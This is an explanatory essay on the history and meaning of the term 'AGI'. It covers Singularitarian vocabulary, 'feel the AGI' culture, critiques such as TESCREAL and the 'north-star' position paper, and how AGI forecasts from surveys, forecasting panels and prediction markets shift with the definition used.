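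Others later used "Singularitarian" differently from Yudkowsky. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", which defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition doesn't require any action. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, other people apply the word to anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is roughly Mark Plus's original meaning. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

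### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted a Singularity as soon as possible, but within months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to make one that would be. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organisation with close ties to Kurzweil, opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley, and people soon confused it with the institute.

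Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its own name. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month and said the change was meant to end the confusion (MIRI 2013).

The institute needed a new name because of the sale, and it chose a bland one after doing market research. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they advised a very general name because an organisation's activities may change. The institute was also giving up everything except research. It had passed its training in rational thinking to another group, and in February MIRI (2013) described its new focus as a shift away from "movement-building".

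This is some of the better evidence that "Singularity" put off the people the institute wanted to impress, because the institute asked them. But the announcement gives no numbers, and the agreement with Singularity University would have required a new name even if researchers had liked the old one. MIRI acknowledged that staff and supporters had "positive associations" with the old name, so it gave up some recognition among insiders in the hope that researchers would take it more seriously.

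The futurist David Wood, by contrast, calls himself a "singularitarian" on his business card and LinkedIn profile. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he hopes that more people will become comfortable doing the same, though in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* he complains that the subject often meets with scorn.

### "Feel the AGI" and "AGI-pilled"

The journalist Karen Hao said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* that when OpenAI made AGI its mission, scientists "really looked down on this term". Altman could not outspend Google, so he recruited with a mission instead. The company attracted a small group of "self-identified AGI believers".

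Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, liked to tell colleagues to "feel the AGI". Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that he had led staff in chanting the phrase at a holiday party, and that employees had made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for their internal chat. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, resigned and publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. His parting advice to colleagues was to "learn to feel the AGI". Sutskever's chant mostly expressed excitement, whereas Leike was urging caution. Both could use the phrase because it expresses only their shared conviction that AGI is real and close. Hao calls the two camps "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect extinction.

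"AGI-pilled" alludes to the film *The Matrix*, whose hero takes a red pill and discovers what the world is really like. In *agi (disambiguation)*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun says the AGI-pilled believe that people will soon build machines more cognitively capable than themselves. Fortune (2025) called the term "a bit of insider slang" whose meaning people dispute, and reported that executives at Anthropic and DeepMind used it for themselves.

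For two years in San Francisco, Sun avoided anyone who claimed to be "building the machine god" and thought "Feel the AGI" was a vague mantra. After deciding to take the subject seriously, Sun asked friends for introductions to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". Sun concluded that AGI is better understood in terms of "faith, field-building, and ingroup signaling" than as a concrete technical milestone. Sun called AGI a "Schelling point", something people converge on without arranging it, and a "shibboleth", a word that shows which group a speaker belongs to.

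Nearly all the evidence for this is anecdotal. A 2025 extract from Hao's book drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, but Hao was investigating the company and did not count who used which words. Sun relied on reading and conversations, and another of Sun's essays, *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, interprets San Francisco slang just as informally. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of the AI safety community, but they studied its institutions, such as web forums, career advice and prize competitions, rather than its vocabulary.

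A study of the vocabulary would have to estimate how often believers and other people use the word, which are the two rates in the job applicant example. Researchers could also send laboratories pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant mentions AGI. Nobody seems to have done either, so the claim about hiring is the weakest. AI companies plausibly prefer AGI-pilled candidates, but the best evidence concerns DeepMind and OpenAI when they were small and the word was still embarrassing.

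### Comparisons with religion

The science journalist John Horgan began his introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by saying he is astonished that smart people believe preposterous things. His two examples were Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Other sceptics call the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", a phrase from the novelist Ken MacLeod.

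Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison in the 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a corrupt world, expected God to replace it with a perfect one, and believed that the faithful would live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In their version, the corrupt world is one of slow brains and ageing bodies, intelligent machines create the perfect one, and people enter it by copying their minds into computers. Geraci also did fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and argued that such promises help the field win prestige and money.

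Yudkowsky's *Principles* fit much of this pattern. In one of them, Apotheosis, he offers every human being the hope of "life without bound, without end". But he also considered the possibility that superintelligent machines might break people up for spare atoms, and he wrote that an end to the world's suffering "can never be a promise", whereas in the ancient texts God guarantees the ending.

Singularitarians often reply, according to the Alignment Forum, that their movement has no authoritarian dogma, requires no mystical beliefs and does not penalise unbelievers. This answers the charge that it is a cult, but Geraci's comparison is about the structure of the story, not how the movement is organised. Kurzweil's reply that his forecasts come from data on computing is more relevant, because people can check the data even if the story appeals to them for religious reasons. Horgan's own example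 illustrates this, since Collins's faith is no reason to doubt his genetics.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao goes further than Geraci, calling the quest for AGI "a faith-based idea" rather than a scientific one. Hao also finds it hard to tell whether Altman believes in it or just finds the belief useful. Since Hao said this in 2025, AI systems have come close to solving ARC-AGI-2, so people who expect rapid progress are not relying on faith alone. The charge better fits some of their other beliefs, such as one researcher's claim to Hao that after AGI "everything becomes perfect", which no benchmark result could support.

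*Are you feeling it?* instead compares AGI to a conspiracy theory, because the idea started on the fringes, though the essay calls the analogy imperfect.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres gave a name to the beliefs that they think drive the race to build AGI. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes these as "seven interlocking ideologies". Their initials make up "TESCREAL":

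- **Transhumanism**: people should use technology to overcome human limits.
- **Extropianism**: the optimistic, mostly libertarian form of transhumanism that More led.
- **Singularitarianism**: people should help to bring about the Singularity.
- **Cosmism**: minds should spread through space and remake it.
- **Rationalism**: here, the movement around LessWrong, which tries to train people to reason better.
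- **Effective altruism**: people should use evidence to do as much good as they can.
- **Longtermism**: what happens to people in the far future matters enormously to what we should do now.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that some of the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the bundle.

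Part of this history is well documented. Yudkowsky wrote that Singularitarianism's intellectual heritage "comes from transhumanism and Extropianism". Sun traces the way people talk about AI to a tiny subculture of transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists.

Critics object to treating the seven as a unit. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying in 2023 to earlier articles by Torres, compared the account to a conspiracy theory and said it overlooked left-wing transhumanists. Transhumanists have included social democrats and religious believers as well as libertarians. In 2024 the writer Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk that the groups share some history but disagree about a great deal. Many effective altruists, for instance, donate to fight malaria and have nothing to do with AI.

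A bigger problem for the thesis is that people inside the bundle want opposite things. Yudkowsky's institute has campaigned for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, while companies with staff from the same subculture are trying to build it. A shared ideology can't fully explain the race to build superintelligence if it also produced some of the fiercest opponents of that race. Money is another obvious reason, since Microsoft could want a large return on its investment in OpenAI without believing in the Singularity.

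The origins of "AGI" also don't settle whether the term has a usable definition. Gebru and Torres argue separately that engineers can't test a system for safety if nobody has specified what it is supposed to do, and that argument doesn't depend on who coined the term.

### Refusing the words

In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) puts "artificial general intelligence" in quotation marks and calls it "a meta marketing term". Monroe defends Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and other critics of AI against online abuse, on a blog billed as "Tech Industry Critique Without Tech-bro-ism". A reader could have guessed much of this from the quotation marks alone. Refusing the word brings recognition from fellow critics and, if Monroe is right, online abuse as well.

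Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also avoids "AGI". According to Sun, he finds it too "religious" and "sci-fi" and prefers "powerful AI". This distances him from the believers' style but not from their forecasts, and executives at his company call themselves AGI-pilled. A listener therefore can't learn much just from someone's refusal to use the word, since Monroe thinks it is hype, while Amodei expects the technology to arrive and wants a more sober name for it. Quotation marks don't necessarily signal doubt either, because writers also need them when they discuss a word itself.

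### Whether a marker can also be a technical term

The word "shibboleth" comes from the biblical Book of Judges. After a battle, the men of Gilead held the crossings of the River Jordan and ordered each traveller to say "shibboleth". Their enemies, the Ephraimites, pronounced it "sibboleth", and the Gileadites killed them. The word is ordinary Hebrew for an ear of grain, or possibly a stream, and it kept its meaning when the Gileadites used it to identify Ephraimites.

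Technical words can also mark group membership. Sun writes of having "updated" towards the view that AI really matters. In probability theory, updating means using an exact rule, Bayes' theorem, to revise a probability in light of evidence. In San Francisco, using the verb also suggests that the speaker knows people who read LessWrong.

The Extropians' word list, in the edition that More (2001) compiled, contains both group slang and technical terms. "Smart-faced" describes people who have taken cognition-enhancing drugs together, and a "hubris" is a group of Extropians. Neither caught on elsewhere. But the list also includes "hypertext", "connectionism" and "ubiquitous computing", which computer scientists and cognitive scientists use without belonging to the group. A word's presence on the list therefore doesn't show whether it has technical content.

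"AGI" may therefore still have technical content even though it marks a group. But people who use a word mainly to recognise each other probably have little reason to define it, and a definition might even divide them. Sutskever and Leike could share a slogan partly because they could use it without saying what they expected AGI to do.

Asking members of the group to classify the same cases would show whether they mean the same thing by a word. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Principles* would probably have agreed on who was a Singularitarian but not on what would count as a Singularity.

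## The dispute over AGI as the goal of AI research

Unlike a slogan such as "feel the AGI", a goal commits people to a research plan. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper from a leading machine learning conference in 2025, argues that AGI should not be the field's guiding goal. Its 16 authors include staff at Google and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They declined to define AGI because they think people mean incompatible things by it. They described six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They accept that AI already had these problems, but claim that talk of AGI makes them worse.

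### Six traps

People who use the same word may wrongly assume that they share a goal, which the position paper calls the illusion of consensus. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, stood beside President Trump at the launch of the Stargate data centre project and said AGI was coming "very, very soon". In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the 16, wondered what listeners thought Son was talking about. The problem arises when people don't notice that they disagree. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms, by contrast, know that they have several incompatible mathematical definitions of it, so they can argue openly about which to use.

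A vague goal can also "supercharge bad science", because researchers can't be shown wrong about a target they haven't described. One team presented a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this was the same as human imagination. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the 16, told Hendrix that AI researchers tend to ask whether a system works, when they should also ask whether it works for the reasons they predicted.

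The third trap is to present a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which scores an agent on how much reward it earns, whatever the reward is for. An agent therefore gets no credit for recognising that a goal is not worth pursuing.

In a "goal lottery", luck or money decides which goal wins. The AI industry once invested heavily in expert systems, while for decades most researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's AI. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit them. The 16 researchers suspect that AGI also owes its success as a goal to incentives. But their history also supports the other side, because AGI was an unfashionable goal with little funding in 2007, and a field that followed only the majority would have dropped it.

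"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. In Mitchell's example, developers train a model on newspapers, fan fiction and pictures of cats, call the mixture "general", and put off asking what it contains, so they can't predict how the model will behave. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including handling many kinds of task and doing things that surprise people.

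The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is that the people whom AI affects have little say in its aims. Image recognition software from large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the companies had still not fixed the problem properly more than eight years after the first reports. This is good evidence of exclusion, but it can't show that the pursuit of AGI made exclusion worse, because the problem came to light in 2015, before AGI was a common corporate goal.

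The paper documents real problems and explains plausibly how a vague goal could make them worse, but it doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. One way to do so would be to check, for instance, whether papers that invoke AGI are less likely to state a hypothesis in advance.

### What the critics would do instead

The 16 researchers recommend describing goals specifically, pursuing many goals instead of one, and letting more disciplines and communities help choose them. This could mean spreading computing power over several approaches. Mitchell would have policymakers ask what a technology should be useful for and what its makers must do to prove that it is.

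If the field insists on a single goal, the critics propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI, but it specifies whom the technology is for, and there are established ways to find out whether a product meets its users' needs. However, OpenAI's charter also commits it to benefiting all of humanity, so the phrase would hardly distinguish the critics from the companies they criticise.

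They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, such as DeepMind's levels. They concede that careful definitions might reduce some of the problems, but say the word encourages hype "no matter how well or poorly defined" it is. So making AGI a technical term would not satisfy them.

The first group of critics thinks AGI promises too much. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) instead rejects the goal as too narrow for what AI could become. It argues that human abilities are not really general, so an AI that matched them would not be general either.

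### The values inside the definitions

Three of the 16 had already compared definitions of AGI in 2024. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that every definition involves choices about what is worth building, even when its writers present it as neutral. The table shows six of these choices. In two of its examples, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can make money, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether it can make coffee.

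| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Suleyman and Bhaskar: turning $100,000 into $1 million within months | Morris and colleagues: a wider range of things people value |
| Are physical tasks required? | Wozniak: yes, it must make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Morris and colleagues: no |
| Must the system be general? | Goertzel: yes | Bostrom: no, matching what human intelligence achieves is enough |
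| Should we compare it with one person or many? | Chollet: one | Bostrom: also with humanity's combined ability |
| Should it judge its own goals? | Legg and Hutter: it need only achieve them | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues: it could also question them |
| Which tasks matter most? | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: those that language models do well | Marcus: arithmetic and logic matter too |

The choice about goals may have the largest consequences. A company that defines intelligence as achieving whatever goal the company sets has no reason to build a system that objects to bad goals. Some people would find a system that objects safer and others would find it alarming, and no experiment on intelligence can settle who is right. Salvaggio concludes that policymakers should read a definition of AGI as a political proposal and ask whether they would accept the proposal without the technology.

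The claim that definitions of AGI contain value choices is the best-supported part of the critics' case, because anyone can check it by reading the definitions. But value choices don't stop a term from being technical. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts a nanny's wages but not a parent's unpaid care, yet two statisticians who follow the same rules will get about the same figure. The choice of what to count matters more when GDP becomes a goal, since a government that cares only about GDP has a reason to favor paid childcare over parental care. The objection to AGI as a north star is similar, in that a definition of AGI may be usable and still direct research toward the wrong goal.

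### Whether vague promises attract money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, tries to explain why such a disputed goal attracts so much investment. Ordinary hype is short-lived because a product comes out, disappoints people and loses its backers. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. People can tell whether a narrowly defined technology such as insulin has failed, because they know what it is supposed to do.

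Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties about AGI. Four concern the technology: what it is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The others concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Each leaves people free to imagine what they like, so an investor hoping for profit and a general hoping for military advantage can support the same project. Warnings about AGI also help its developers, because they make the developers seem like the people to consult about its dangers. Altman testified to the US Senate about them in May 2023, and he co-founded Worldcoin, which markets itself as financial and identity infrastructure for the age of AI.

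The paper's evidence consists of public statements and funding rounds. OpenAI's round of up to $40 billion in April 2025 was the largest that any private technology start-up had raised. This shows that grand promises and money went together, but OpenAI also had a hugely popular product, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of the promises from that of the product. It also wrongly places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development after Altman's testimony, when the letter came nearly two months earlier.

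The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a stronger example, the $30 billion valuation that Sutskever's new company reached in March 2025. The company had not released a product, so investors were paying for a promise. But it had promised "superintelligence", which suggests that a company can attract investment without using the word "AGI".

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue more bluntly in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement (the subject of the TESCREAL thesis). They also think the promise of AGI gives leaders an excuse to neglect present problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, has said, for example, that we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender add that such promises helped motivate a ten-year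 ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

These examples were chosen to support an argument, and some are weaker than others. Legislators might want to block state laws simply to spare companies from following fifty sets of rules. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of the pair's book, complains that their picture of AI's abilities would have been accurate in 2020. That is a fair objection to their dismissal of what AI can do, but not to their charge about who benefits, since people can also profit from a promise that comes true.

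One of their own examples complicates the charge. They call the $100 billion profit test "much more well-defined" than the other definitions, and it is also the one with the most money attached. Vagueness helps a speaker who wants to excite a large audience, but each party to a contract has a reason to want precise terms, so financial interest can make a definition either more or less precise.

Companies also became less keen on the word "AGI" for a time. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* described the industry as "collectively backing off" and included Altman and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, among its examples. Hanna and Bender could reply that executives dropped the word once it stopped being useful to them. But if self-interest explains both using the word and avoiding it, the theory needs to predict which will happen. Mitchell made such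 a prediction in March 2025, telling Hendrix that organisations would soon declare AGI achieved because so much money had gone into it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) would deny them that power by treating AGI as a contested area of research, not a milestone that the "winning" company can declare.

### Marcus's case that the meaning is clear

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus disputes the claim that nobody knows what AGI means. He says the definition has been "reasonably clear" for a long time: AGI is any flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond)" a person's. Goertzel and Legg approved this wording in 2023, and Voss had no objection. Marcus attributes the confusion to companies and enthusiasts who later changed the definition to suit themselves. He notes that if AGI means $100 billion in profits, the iPhone achieved it long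 ago.

Marcus is right that the profit test abandoned the original idea, but the economic reading of AGI predates OpenAI. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industry and war, and Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005.

The three founders who approved the sentence might also disagree about which machines it describes, since "comparable" sets no threshold. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model had done, as Aguilera Briones points out. They disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, as one would expect if they lacked a shared criterion.

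Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed concrete tests. These include explaining the plot and the characters' motives after watching a film, doing the same for a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. To pass, a single system had to succeed at three of the five tasks. This is close to an operational definition, but Marcus also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skills and requires full marks in ten mental abilities. A system could pass three of the five tasks and still fall well short of that standard. Marcus's sentence therefore works as a description of an aspiration. The tests are technical, but even Marcus has not treated them as the only meaning of "AGI".

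4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) defends AGI on the grounds that Marcus rejects. It argues that AGI may make no sense as a scientific goal but is coherent as the name of a technology that does enough intellectual tasks to make human intelligence uneconomic. The technology need not do every task, because many of them seem to come bundled together. Whether it has made human intelligence uneconomic is testable, at least in principle. But the two defenders disagree about what the term means, so the fact that each finds it clear is not good evidence that it is.

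### Vague words that have guided science

Another defence is that scientists often make progress before they can define their subject. Science News' *Scientists sometimes conceal a lack of knowledge with vague words* gives the example of the word "gene", which Wilhelm Johannsen coined in 1909, decades before anyone knew how DNA worked. According to a review that Norwood quotes in *The Virtue of Vagueness*, Francis Crick thought molecular biology would have stalled if he and James Watson had worried about defining the gene in the 1950s.

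This is a good answer to the claim that research must begin with a definition. But geneticists had more than a word, because they could cross two plants or flies, predict the proportions of different offspring, and count them. Genes also existed regardless of what anyone called them, so experiments could correct a mistaken idea of what they were. AGI is something people intend to build, so no experiment can show that a particular definition of it, such as the ability to make coffee, is the correct one.

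The choice of examples is also biased, because people remember the vague ideas that worked out. Science News notes that some scientific terms turn out to be "decoys leading to dead ends". Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. The history of science therefore supports tolerating a vague aspiration for a while, particularly if it leads to experiments that can fail, but it doesn't make the aspiration a technical term.

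### A direction that gets less useful on the way

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. The vague name is good enough to steer by from far away, but people argue more about exactly where to go as the car gets closer.

Suppose two passengers in a car want to go to different cities, 50 miles apart. When the car is 2,500 miles from both, the directions to them differ by only about one degree, so the passengers can postpone the argument. When it is 50 miles from both, the directions differ by 60 degrees. Similarly, in 2007, someone who wanted an AI to do most paid work and someone who wanted it to learn like a child could agree that a better chess program would not achieve either goal.

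The comparison explains how people could cooperate for years without defining AGI, and why they argue more now that AI is so capable. It defends AGI as an aspiration, but mainly for the past, because a vague name for a destination becomes less useful when people arrive. It also assumes that the possible destinations are close together. Mitchell used to work on technology to help people with communication and other tasks, which was never meant to replace human abilities. Someone with that goal might want to drive in another direction from the start.

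Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has a similar picture but draws the opposite conclusion about using the word today. AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, writes Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, and the best systems are now inside it. People once expected AI to improve evenly, so that it would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, it is far better at some things than others, and may meet one definition years before another. Toner would replace the word with specific milestones, each chosen for its consequences:

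- AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses.
- AI that can maintain its own supply of energy and chips, and so no longer needs people.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

Toner takes the prospect of extremely advanced AI seriously, and her advice is much the same as the position paper's first recommendation. She would keep "superintelligence" as a vague direction for now, because current AI is still far from most versions of it. A LessWrong post about the essay, also called *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, doubts that even this use of the term will last. The post suggests that superintelligence is not that far away in fields where a computer can check the answers.

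## How the definition used changes the forecast date

If AI meets some definitions of AGI years before others, as Toner expects, a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on the forecaster's definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the wording can matter. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues.

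Of these researchers, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Another question, which 774 researchers answered, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for that was a 50% chance by 2116.

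The two dates seem incompatible. An occupation consists of tasks, such as a nurse taking blood, noticing that a patient looks worse and explaining a prescription. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a nurse does, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. For both questions, respondents were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

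### Explaining a gap of 69 years

In a similar 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents put full automation 122 years away, and the two dates were more than sixty years apart. The gap was again more than sixty years in 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who feared a world war might have given later dates for full automation. That could explain a difference of a few years, but it could move the midpoint by 69 years only if a large share of respondents expected a disruption lasting decades.

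Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace their staff. This is plausible because Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake in their study of AGI forecasting, writing that full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. Or respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

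The order of the questions probably mattered too. Before the full automation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This would have brought the hardest cases to mind. Suppose someone thinks that, for each of twenty hard tasks, there is a 90% chance that machines will be able to do it by 2047. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A respondent who pictures one typical task may answer 90%, while one who has just searched for exceptions will answer closer to 12%. Real tasks aren't independent, since one breakthrough could make many of them possible, but the effect would be in the same direction.

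Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is "a very high bar", and people apparently notice how high it is only when prompted. Researchers could test this by asking half of the respondents about specific occupations before asking them about HLMI.

The answers also depended on the format of the question, even when the definition of HLMI was the same. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. The published figure of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the HLMI answers with those on full automation, which gave a median of 2073. Most people who cite the survey give only the 2047 figure.

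None of these dates is a good guide to what will happen now. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A follow-up survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

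### A stricter definition in 2026

A more recent panel also gave a date around the middle of the century, but for a different target. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
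- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, said 2047. The experts' 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the typical expert's even-odds date is around 2057.

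The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is different from the chance that it exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew criticism for reporting answers to a similar question as if they were ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected the wording. A future vote is a sensible way to settle a question that no single test can settle, but it requires each panelist to predict how colleagues will apply the definition. The percentages therefore keep some of the vagueness they were supposed to remove.

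### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has tried to avoid relying on a vote. Its two long-running questions about general AI each list tests that a single system must pass.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the easier one. According to the criteria in Metaculus (2023), the system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
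- work out what the pronouns refer to in at least 90% of a set of tricky sentences;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example. This requirement stops someone from bundling four narrow programs together and calling them general.

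The harder question omits the word "weakly". Manifold, a website where people bet play money, has a copy that lists the criteria, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also assemble a model car from the car's instructions, which requires a robot, and score highly on a wide range of exam questions and on programming problems.

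In late October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) gave a median forecast of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki shows a forecast of September 2032 for general AI. The dates are about five years apart, although people could reasonably call either system "AGI".

The forecast for the easier question has been moving later. It was once 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. By February 2025 Metaculus showed 2026, and by June it showed February 2027. By late October the question was still open, and the expected date had moved another eight months later, a longer period than had passed since June.

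AI was improving quickly during this period, so a lack of progress probably isn't the explanation. A better one comes from a Manifold bettor who bet against weak AGI because of the requirements for *Montezuma's Revenge* and a unified system. A company has little to gain from making its best chatbot explore an old video game within 100 hours, and the Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019. The criteria are fairly precise, but such a question stays open until somebody runs the tests, regardless of what AI can do.

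Not everyone accepts the harder criteria as a definition of AGI either. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the first system to meet them will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Bettors give a 76% chance that it won't be. The market is tiny, so this number is weak evidence, but the creator's worry is reasonable. A rigid model that could not develop really new abilities might still pass every test on the list.

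### Forecasts from 2026 and what they forecast

Several well-known forecasters now expect AGI within about three years, but they mean different things by the term. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Minimal AGI only has to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years and sets a higher standard for it. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reported in October that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested an "Einstein test", in which developers train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A Chinese report, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026),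 describes another version, in which the model's knowledge stops at 1901 and it must produce Einstein's 1905 papers.

The Einstein test is a good way to find out whether a system can have an important original idea, because the answer can't be in its training data. But a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model might fail because it had too little training data, not because it lacked ability. Almost every human would fail too. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires a system to match the greatest human intellectual achievements, while Legg's requires only what people can typically do.

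The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a similarly high standard with "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which must be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster.

| Forecast | What the system must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | What people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
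| Hassabis, October 2026 | Everything the human mind can do | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Beat the 90th percentile of professionals at most non-physical tasks, at a limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

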